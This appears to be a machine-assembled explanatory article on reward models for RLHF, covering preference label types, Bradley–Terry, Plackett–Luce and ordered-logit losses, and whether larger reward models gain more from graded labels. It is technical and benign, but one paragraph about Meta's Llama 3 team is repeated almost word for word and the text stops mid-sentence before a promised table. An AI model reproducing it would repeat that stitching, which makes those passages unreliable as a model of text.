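# Reward-model size and the value of richer preference labels

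## Reward models, kinds of preference label, and the question of size

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers train it on preference judgements from people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a language model. An annotator may record only which of two responses is better, or also by how much, or may rank several responses. Reward models also come in many sizes, and it is an open question whether a large one benefits more from the extra detail than a small one does. A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on finer labels, more comparisons of the plain kind or a larger reward model. If finer labels mainly help large models, it makes sense to buy the two together, whereas if they mainly help small models, they are a partial substitute for size.

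Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that ChatGPT made famous. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference judgements and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the annotators in this last step because nobody could read and judge every response.

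### Scalar and generative reward models

Most reward models are scalar reward models, which much of the literature calls discriminative. The developer takes a pre-trained language model and replaces its output layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. A generative reward model keeps the output layer. It receives a prompt, two responses and an instruction to compare them, and it writes a verdict such as "A", in some versions after writing out its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists a third type, the implicit reward, in which developers train the language model directly on the preferences and calculate a reward from the probabilities it gives to responses. This type has no separate reward model whose size could be varied.

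Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every response, but a generative reward model gives a verdict. The usual workaround is to pair each new response with a reference response and use the probability that the model gives to the verdict "the new one is better" as the reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each type from the same 3-billion-parameter language model, using the same preference data. The generative one was significantly better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks, but most of its advantage disappeared when it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Part of their explanation is that the probability of the verdict often collapses after the model reasons, which makes it a poor measure of quality.

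Other comparisons disagree about which type is more accurate. In *GRAM* (2025), the scalar model did better on test data that resembled the training data, and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data. At 70 billion parameters, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite of the 3-billion result. Its plain scalar model scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, while its generative models, trained on the same response pairs, scored between 86.1 and 90.0. The benchmarks and training recipes vary too much to attribute any of these differences to size. An experiment on size should at least use only one type of reward model.

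### Kinds of preference label

Suppose a model gives four responses to the prompt "Why does the Earth have seasons?" Response A explains the tilt of the Earth's axis and adds that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Response B gives the tilt in one sentence. Response C does the same in other words. Response D incorrectly states that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer.

| Kind of label | What an annotator might record | What the label leaves out |
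|---|---|---|
| Binary comparison | A is better than B; A is better than D | That the first choice is close and the second is not |
| Graded comparison | A is slightly better than B; A is much better than D | Anything about pairs that the annotator did not see |
| Tie (a graded comparison at level zero) | B and C are about equally good | Any small difference between them |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C, then D | That B and C are nearly equal and D is far behind |
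| Absolute rating | A 5, B 4, C 4, D 1, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Any preference between B and C |

A richer label is a graded comparison or a ranking rather than a binary comparison. A graded comparison also shows how much better one response is than the other, while a ranking orders more than two responses. A single ranking of four responses gives the order within all six possible pairs.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a graded comparison as a whole number from −K to K. The sign shows which response is better, the magnitude shows how strong the preference is, and zero means that the annotator finds the two about equal or is unsure. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that binary comparison is the special case with only two levels. For experiments, researchers can therefore merge "slightly better" with "better" to remove some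 information on purpose, then train on both versions of the same data. According to Lambert, most developers also merge the grades in practice, even when they have paid for them.

Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a data set of more than 40,000 items, cannot label two responses as tied. They choose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or declare both invalid. The earlier HelpSteer2 project had also left out the tie option, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. An item can still receive an overall score of zero when the scores of the three annotators who agree most closely average out near zero. Both projects drop such items from training (22% of the samples in HelpSteer2). These zeros mostly reflect disagreement among annotators rather than a considered judgement that the two responses are equally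 good.

The grades are also noisy. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured annotator agreement at 0.489, where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.878 only after they removed outlying judgements, disputed items and zeros. In HelpSteer3, one contractor's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while another's mostly gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, though the second group's prompts may also have been easier. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing throughout the data set.

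Absolute ratings differ from all of these because the annotator scores each response separately. HelpSteer2 has ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses, and the two largely agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the grade and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into comparisons afterwards would miss those preferences. Rankings provide richer information but put a greater burden on annotators, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

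### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward r and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

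A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so a single score means little without another to compare it with. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same rule to rankings.

Training then looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. For one comparison, the loss to minimise is

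loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, 0.69 when the two are level and 1.31 when the chosen response trails by 1. The formula doesn't take into account how strong the preference was, so it treats "A over B" and "A over D" the same way. In both cases, widening the chosen response's lead always lowers the loss a little further.

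A reward model can still learn the strength of a preference indirectly. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the average loss over those 100 labels is lowest when the reward gap is about 1, so the proportion of votes determines the gap. But preference data sets usually keep only one final label per pair, so the model has to infer the proportion from many similar pairs. A graded label provides an estimate of that proportion for each pair. How well a reward model can do without graded labels may depend on its size, which is one reason to expect size to affect their value, though the direction of the effect is less obvious.

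Afsharrad and colleagues therefore require a reward model that learns from grades to get both the sign and the magnitude of the reward difference right. The magnitude matters because reinforcement learning uses it. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues describe a common algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The language model produces several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose that responses A, B, C and D get rewards of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. C is below the mean of zero, so training makes it less likely. If the rewards are instead 2, 1.1, 0.9 and −4, the order and the mean are the same, but C is above the mean, so training makes it more likely.

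### Capacity and parameter count

Capacity is the range of functions that a reward model can learn. No one measures it directly, so researchers usually use the parameter count instead. Developers often publish this count, and researchers can vary it by choosing different sizes from a family of models that share a training recipe.

Parameter count is an imperfect stand-in for a reward model's ability, because a reward model starts from an existing language model, and two language models of equal size may have learned different things. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was a better starting point for their HelpSteer2 reward models than Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same number of parameters but lacks the instruction training. It also worked better than Nemotron 4 340B, which is almost five times as large. Similarly, on the RewardBench leaderboard of October 2024, a reward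 model with 27 billion parameters scored 93.8 and one with 340 billion scored 92.0, although their developers had also used different preference data. Comparisons across model families therefore mix the effects of size and pre-training. Comparing several sizes from one family is a much better test, though even then the larger models may have seen more text.

### Label gain and interaction

The label gain is a reward model's performance with richer labels minus its performance with binary labels, for the same model and the same response pairs or sets. The interaction is the change in the label gain as the reward model gets larger. The accuracies in this table are invented and come from no experiment:

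| Invented accuracies (%) | Binary labels | Richer labels | Label gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Large reward model | 80 | 85 | 5 |

The interaction is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. If the 85 were 82, richer labels would help both models by 2 points and the interaction would be zero. If it were 81, the interaction would be −1. Richer labels help both models in all three cases, but they help the larger model more only in the first.

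Published results often cover just one model size, so they can't show whether the gain from richer labels depends on size. Wang and colleagues, for example, used HelpSteer2 data to compare a plain Bradley–Terry loss with two losses that use the strength of the preference, all at 70 billion parameters. The plain loss scored 91.5 on RewardBench and the others scored 91.5 and 92.7, so the richer labels added either nothing or 1.2 points, depending on the loss. One hint from industry that the gain shrinks as models grow is Lambert's report that Meta's Llama 3 team dropped a strength term used in Llama 2 because they saw diminishing improvements "after scaling". That could refer to more data as easily as to larger models, so I would not put much weight on it.

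Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 3 team dropped a strength term that Llama 2 had used, because they saw diminishing improvements "after scaling". This is one hint from industry that the gain shrinks with larger models, but it is weak evidence because "scaling" could as easily mean more data.

An interaction between model size and label type is also harder to detect than a label gain, because it is the difference between the gains at two model sizes. In *ResponseRank* (2025), adding annotators' own statements of strength ("slight" or "clear") raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.6 points over the plain loss, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). Suppose each of the four accuracies needed to measure an interaction has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, which is about what a test of 3,000 items gives at 92% accuracy. The label gain then has a standard error of 0.7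 points and the interaction has one of 1.0, so the interaction would have to reach about 2 points to be distinguishable from zero.

The unit of measurement can also change the answer. In the version of the invented table where both models gain 2 points, the small model's error rate falls from 30% to 28% and the large model's from 20% to 18%. Richer labels have therefore removed 7% of the small model's errors and 10% of the large model's, so the interaction is zero when measured in points but positive when measured as the share of errors removed. The problem is worst near the top of a benchmark, where a strong model has little room to improve. Wang and colleagues, in the HelpSteer3 paper, switched from RewardBench to RM-Bench partly for this reason. The best models had passed 95% on RewardBench, while the best earlier result on RM-Bench was 70.1%.

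## What a ranking adds to separate comparisons

An annotator who ranks the four responses about the seasons settles the order of all six pairs, but the ranking contains less information than six separate comparisons could. K responses form K(K−1)/2 pairs and have K! = K × (K−1) × … × 1 possible orders. A ranking therefore carries at most log2(K!) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most about 4.6 bits, while six separate comparisons could give up to six.

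| Responses ranked | Implied pairs | Possible orders | Maximum information (bits) | Bits per implied pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 0.51 |

The real figure is usually lower, because some orders are more likely than others. Response D gets the science wrong, so nearly every annotator will put it last. If that were certain, only the order of A, B and C would be in doubt, and the ranking would carry at most 2.6 bits.

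The implied pairs carry less than one bit each because they are not independent. Six yes-or-no answers have 64 possible patterns, and 40 of those contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, because putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Errors in the implied pairs are not independent either. If an annotator misreads B and puts it last, the labels for B against C and B against D are both wrong. With a different annotator for each pair, one misreading would affect only one label.

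A ranking gives a hint about how strong the preferences are, which comparisons of unconnected pairs do not. In the order A, B, C, D, the reward gap between A and D includes the gap between A and B, so it must be larger. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use this hint to train reward models for simulated robots. But a ranking can't replace a graded label, because it doesn't show how far D is behind C.

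### Two ways to train on a ranking

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on until only one is left. If r₁ is the reward of the response in first place, r₂ the reward of the one in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)],

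where the product runs over the places k = 1 to K. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that a reward model gives A, B and D rewards of 2, 1 and −1. The chance that an annotator ranks them in that order is

P(A, B, D) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁻¹) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.705 × 0.881 = 0.62.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 0.48.

The alternative is rank-breaking, in which the developer splits the ranking into its implied pairs and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each. In the example, the probabilities are 0.73 for A over B, 0.95 for A over D and 0.88 for B over D. Their product is 0.61, which gives a total loss of 0.49, so the two methods give nearly the same result here.

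Each pair's probability is correct on its own. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A comes above B in the orders A-B-D, A-D-B and D-A-B, whose probabilities of 0.62, 0.08 and 0.03 add up to the same 0.73. The error comes from multiplying the pairs' probabilities together as if three annotators had judged them separately. Here, this assigns 6% of the probability to cycles, which no ranking can produce. The pairs also overlap more in longer rankings, since a ranking of nine responses consists of only eight choices but breaks into 36 pairs.

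*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites a proof that, with enough data, the Plackett–Luce likelihood uses rankings more efficiently than rank-breaking does. It also cites a later paper in which rank-breaking needed less computation and worked better in practice.

Both methods use only the order of the responses, so they would treat a list with quality scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and proposes a loss that gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in scores, but this requires a score for every response as well as a ranking.

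### InstructGPT's rankings

OpenAI used rank-breaking for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that preceded ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's training data had 33,000 prompts, so the total must have been between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

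When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together like separate comparisons, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. This happened because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the model to the same response eight times.

The researchers solved this by keeping all pairs from one prompt together in one training batch. The reward model scores each response once, and the loss is the average over all the pairs. This took much less computation and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine responses counts for no more than a ranking of four, even though it can hold four times as much information.

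All of these reward models had 6 billion parameters. The researchers avoided 175-billion-parameter reward models partly because training them could be unstable. Larger reward models may memorise repeated responses more easily. If so, an experiment that shuffled the pairs would underestimate the value of rankings, especially for large models.

### Comparisons of the two losses

Katkuri and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce and rank-breaking on the same kind of rankings. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, ranked three, four or five images by how close the task was to completion. A small neural network learned a reward from these rankings, and the robot learned from that reward. Every method in this table collected four labels per round of training, and the figures are average success rates over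 five runs.

| Labels and loss | Open drawer (%) | Close door (%) | Press button (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, Bradley–Terry | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 3, rank-breaking | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 4, rank-breaking | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 5, rank-breaking | 89 | 47 | 7 |

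Rank-breaking did better in six of the nine matched comparisons, but five runs are too few to tell the methods apart, and some averages have standard errors of about 20 points. The clearest difference, 26% against 7% for pressing the button, had a p-value of 0.045, or 0.405 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Rankings also did not clearly beat separate pairs, even though a ranking of five implies ten times as many pairs per label.

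Choi and colleagues also compared a pairwise loss with a listwise one on eight simulated robot tasks. The reward model learned from recorded clips of robot behaviour, which a program labelled using the simulator's true reward. The pairwise loss gave a higher success rate on five tasks with 500 labels and on six with 1,000. This is weak evidence against Plackett–Luce, because their listwise loss only approximated it. Their loss modelled which clip would come first rather than the whole order, and it used evenly spaced target scores, although nothing in the labels suggested even spacing.

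Their comparison of ranked lists with independent pairs is more informative. Both methods used 500 labels and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Averaged over the eight tasks, the success rate was 46% with ranked lists and 40% with independent pairs. When they trained the reward models for 5,000 passes instead of 300, the rates rose to 75% and 57%, so the lists' advantage grew from about 5 points to 18. A difference in training could therefore be mistaken for a difference in capacity in an experiment on model size. The lists' advantage can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the two methods also used different clips.

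Choi and colleagues also tried their ranked lists with a more complex reward model, a transformer that accounts for the order of events in a clip. It did not reliably improve on the simple reward model, possibly because it overfitted. This goes against the idea that a more capable reward model benefits more from rankings, but the transformer differs from the simple one in design as well as capacity.

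All of these are control tasks with small networks. The network in Katkuri and colleagues' experiments has roughly 100,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, tens of thousands of times fewer than a typical language-model reward model. The results may not carry over to text.

*LiPO* is more relevant because Liu and colleagues worked with language models. They trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on ranked responses, without a separate reward model. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model supplied the labels. Pairwise, Plackett–Luce and weighted losses all did better with lists of more than two responses, though only the weighted loss improved steadily as the lists got longer. But longer lists contain more responses as well as more detailed labels, and either could explain the gain.

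### Choosing which pairs to keep

A developer can also collect several responses and keep only one pair. In best-of-N data, a language model generates N responses to a prompt and an annotator picks the best. The training pair is that response and either the worst or a random one of the others. The usual argument for a large N is that the chosen response will be better. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that the result also depends on which comparisons the data set contains.

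They first analyse a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the language model. Let F be the fraction of the language model's responses that are no better than a given response. If any particular response is rare, it is about N × F^(N−1) times as likely to be the best of N as to be an ordinary draw. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the logarithm of this ratio. The reward gap between two responses is then approximately

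gap = (N − 1) × ln(F₁ / F₂).

Suppose one response has F = 0.9 and another has F = 0.5. Their reward gap is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8, which corresponds to preference probabilities of 64% and 98%. A wide gap helps when labels are scarce, because a small error in the estimated rewards won't reverse the order. However, the gap widens with N even though the responses stay the same, so it doesn't measure how much better one response is.

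The disadvantage of a large N is less varied comparisons. Almost every pair includes one of the very best responses, and if the rejected response is always the worst, almost every pair compares the best with the worst. In the seasons example, the reward model would be trained on A against D but never on A against B or B against C, which a full ranking of the four responses would include. Pukdee and colleagues use "connectivity" to mean how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test.

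Their experiments with synthetic data showed both effects. A larger N gave better accuracy with few training pairs, but N = 2 was at least as good with 8,192 pairs or more. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

On real prompts, where a strong reward model supplied the preferences, a larger N again helped when there were few pairs. N = 16 with 2,048 pairs was as accurate as N = 2 with 8,192 pairs, although it needed twice as many generated responses. With more pairs, N = 2 matched the larger N but did not surpass it. The reward model being trained was an 8-billion-parameter language model in which only a final linear layer was trainable, so this experiment does not show how the best N changes with reward-model size.

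The quality of the available responses also matters. On a safety data set, Pukdee and colleagues improved accuracy by making low-scoring responses more common before choosing the best of four, while making high-scoring responses more common reduced it. A reward model for safety has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, which is harder to learn from mostly excellent responses.

Katkuri and colleagues saw a similar effect with full rankings. In a small test on the drawer task, they collected only one ranking of three images per round. The success rate over three runs was 27% with randomly chosen images and 93% with images from different stages of the task. The choice of images mattered far more than the choice between the two losses on the same task, so the label gain compares formats on the same responses.

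### What a ranking costs annotators

Rankings save reading time. Liu and colleagues note that a ranked list lets an annotator read the prompt once for several responses. To rank four responses, an annotator reads one prompt and four responses. Labelling the six pairs as separate tasks would mean reading the prompt six times and 12 responses in total. Two pairs from different prompts involve about as much reading as the ranking, but they provide at most 2 bits of information instead of 4.6.

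The saving in judgements is smaller. Choi and colleagues built their rankings by inserting each new item into an ordered list, starting with a comparison near the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Ranking four responses this way can take five comparisons, only one fewer than labelling every pair. Ranking nine can take 21 instead of 36.

Allowing ties greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank longer lists. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, 100 comparisons were enough to sort about 47 clips into roughly nine groups of equal quality, which implied labels for around 1,100 pairs. But each comparison depends on the result of the previous one, so annotators can't split the work on a single list.

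Picking only the best response is easier than ranking them all, but the saving is less than Pukdee and colleagues suggest. A knockout tournament among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 when N is 16. The figure they give for comparisons, at most log2(N) rounded up, is actually the number of rounds. Their 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, whereas the equally accurate set of 8,192 pairs with N = 2 would take 8,192. A large N saves annotation time only if people can pick out the best response much faster than by comparing two at a time. Pukdee and colleagues suggest this may be easy with images, but it seems less likely with long texts.

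There is little direct evidence on how long rankings take or how consistent they are. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives faster collection as the reason for using rankings but does not report how much time they saved. The contractors who produced its training data agreed 72.6% of the time. The paper cites 73% agreement among researchers on an earlier summarisation project, whose reward model learned from separate pairs. Ranking does not seem to have made the judgements much less consistent, but the two projects had different tasks and annotators. A better test would give the same annotators the same responses in both formats and time them, but there seems to be no published study that does this.

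## How graded labels enter the training loss

The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores grades, so a developer who wants to use them must change the loss. Researchers have proposed several changes, all based on the reward gap, Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected). They differ in the size of the gap they target and how strongly they train the model towards it.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Numbers for each grade, strongest first |
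|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | None |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −w × log σ(Δ) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p × log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−Δ) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Ordered logit | −log P(observed grade) | Learned from the data |

Meta introduced the margin loss with Llama 2 in 2023, for grades that ran from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss for HelpSteer2, which has only three grades in each direction. Apple researchers used soft labels in 2024. The example values in the table come from Afsharrad and colleagues, who also proposed the ordered logit loss.

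Suppose a reward model currently scores A above D by 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as this gap widens. Training widens the gap if the gradient is negative, and a gradient further from zero changes the gap more strongly. The plain loss has a gradient of σ(1) − 1 = −0.27 whatever the annotator's grade. A margin of 3 changes the gradient to σ(1 − 3) − 1 = −0.88, and a scale of 3 changes it to 3 × (−0.27) = −0.81. A soft label of 0.65 gives a gradient of σ(1) − 0.65 = +0.08, so training narrows the gap slightly.

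| Grade | Plain | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | −0.27 | −0.88 | −0.81 | −0.22 |
| Better | −0.27 | −0.73 | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Slightly better | −0.27 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Negligibly better | −0.27 | −0.27 | No such grade | +0.08 |

### The reward gap each loss aims for

With the margin loss, a stronger preference needs a wider reward gap to reach the same loss. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of zero under the plain loss, so the gradient becomes small only when the gap is well above 3. Even then, widening the gap still lowers the loss slightly.

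Wang and colleagues compare the scaled loss to sampling a pair more often when the preference is stronger, so a "much better" pair counts as three copies of a "slightly better" one. The scaled loss sets no target for the size of any gap. If the reward model can fit every pair separately, the scaled loss widens all of their gaps without limit, as the plain loss does, but at different speeds.

A soft label sets a target for the reward gap Δ. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p, so the target is ln(p / (1 − p)). For the four example values of p, the targets are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. If the gap for a "slightly better" pair exceeds 1.1, training reduces it.

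The losses also give different results when labels conflict. Suppose four pairs are so similar that the reward model has to give them all the same reward gap. In three of them, the annotator finds the first response much better, and in the fourth, the annotator finds the second response slightly better. The plain loss weights the four labels equally and produces a gap of 1.1, while soft labels produce 1.2. The scaled loss gives the first three labels a combined weight nine times that of the fourth and produces a gap of 2.2. The margin loss produces 3.7. The same four labels can therefore lead to very different rewards, which would affect a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the size of the rewards.

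### Learning the thresholds

Developers choose the numbers in the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The data don't determine whether the margin for "much better" should be 2, 3 or 5, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to retune these numbers whenever the grades change. They instead propose the ordered logit model, which statisticians have long used for survey answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

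The model divides the possible reward gaps into ranges, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds between them along with the reward model. The probability of a grade is

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − Δ) − σ(lower threshold − Δ).

Suppose that training has put the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for preferences in the other direction. I chose these values for illustration. For a reward gap of 1, the model gives:

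| Grade | Range of gaps | Probability | Gradient if the annotator chose this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | Above 3 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 | −0.50 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.44 |
| Other response better, by any amount | Below −0.5 | 0.18 | +0.74 to +0.98 |

For the top grade, the ordered logit loss is identical to a margin loss whose margin is the highest threshold, so the gradient is again −0.88. For the middle grades, it resembles a soft-label loss because it is lowest in the middle of the range. Here, the loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 1, so the gradient is zero.

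The model also handles ties naturally. Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept the ties in HelpSteer2, which are the items with an overall score of zero. Wang and colleagues dropped these items, 22% of the total, which would explain why their training set has 6,766 pairs and Afsharrad and colleagues' has 8,677.

When the thresholds are learned, they can grow without limit. If every training pair already falls in the right range, each doubling of all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss then has no finite minimum, and in their experiments the thresholds did keep growing. They fixed this by adding a penalty on large thresholds, but the developer still has to choose its strength, so some manual tuning remains.

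They tested two versions of the ordered logit. The symmetric version assumes that "A much better than B" is as strong as "B much better than A", so it learns three thresholds instead of six. They also tried an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap falls on the wrong side of. The published formula for this loss gives "about equal" and "slightly better" the same range of gaps. This looks like an indexing error, and if the code has it too, the experiments understate how well the method works.

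### How the losses compare on benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows their average accuracies for the three older losses and the symmetric ordered logit, with the best of the four in bold.

| Benchmark and training data | Language model | Margin (%) | Scaled (%) | Soft label (%) | Ordered logit (%) |
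|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| | Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| | Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | **65.7** | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
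| | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | **64.7** |
| | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | **63.7** |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | **67.6** |
| | Mistral | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | **61.5** |

The ordered logit came first in seven of the 12 comparisons. It averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and 63.8% on RM-Bench across the six settings on each benchmark. Among the older methods, the scaled loss did best on RewardBench, with 76.8%, and the margin loss did best on RM-Bench, with 62.8%. The symmetric version beat the asymmetric one in 10 of the 12 comparisons and the all-threshold loss in nine.

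The ordered logit is probably the best default among these methods, but the evidence is modest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and several wins are by less than a point. No loss was consistently second-best. Soft labels, for example, had the highest RewardBench score for Zephyr on HelpSteer2 and the lowest for Llama on the same data.

These tables do not measure the gain from graded labels, because every method in them uses the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues compare the ordered logit with the plain binary loss in a separate error analysis, but only for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The models are also nearly the same size, so the tables cannot show whether the gain depends on model size.

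The choice of loss could hide or create an apparent effect of model size on the benefit from graded labels. For Llama on HelpSteer2, the best treatment of the labels, the ordered logit, scored 12 points higher on RewardBench than the worst, soft labels. If a plain loss had scored 78%, the gain from graded labels would have been +6 points with the ordered logit and −6 with soft labels. An experiment on size therefore needs to tune the loss at each size, or at least try more than one loss. Otherwise, margins that happen to suit the large model could make it seem to benefit more from graded labels.

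The HelpSteer2 experiments at 70 billion parameters do include a plain baseline. The scaled loss gained 1.2 points over it, but unevenly: accuracy rose by 3.2 points on difficult chat comparisons and 2.7 on safety, but fell by 1.9 on reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison, starting from a reward model they had already trained to predict absolute helpfulness ratings. That model scored 93.0 before the extra training. It scored 92.7 after training with the plain loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss, so only the scaled loss improved it. The label gain was 1.0 points, about the same as before, even though the model had already learned something about preference strength from the ratings.

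They also adapted the three losses to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. On the two response-quality tests that had error bars, the three versions' scores were too close to rank them.

A loss can do well on benchmarks without teaching the reward model much about preference strength. Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether their Llama reward models could predict the grades of 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. For the older losses, they fitted thresholds to the reward model after training.

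| Loss | Exact grade (%) | Within one grade (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 10.9 | 37.1 |
| Margin | 16.1 | 48.7 |
| Soft label | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| Ordered logit | 29.7 | 72.5 |

Random guessing among the seven grades would be right about 14% of the time, so the reward gaps from the older losses carried little information about the exact grade. The scaled loss did worst, which makes sense because it does not train the model toward a particular gap. Even the ordered logit model predicted the exact grade only 29.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% on its training data, because it had partly memorised the grades.

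### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators may use the same grades differently. Two recent methods avoid this problem by relying only on the order of preference strengths, for example that A is preferred over D more strongly than over B.

*ResponseRank* ranks whole comparisons by strength of preference. It first groups comparisons for which the evidence about strength should mean the same thing, such as all those by one annotator. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and applies the Plackett–Luce model to their reward gaps. An artificial item with a fixed gap of zero always comes last, which trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. If a group has only one comparison, the loss equals the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

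Suppose two comparisons in a group both have a reward gap of 1, and the evidence suggests that the first preference is stronger. The gradient is −0.58 for the first gap and +0.15 for the second, so training widens the first and narrows the second without anyone having to choose a target size for either.

The evidence about strength can come from several sources. On MultiPref, a data set in which four people judged each pair of responses, the researchers tried three of them and averaged the results over 30 runs:

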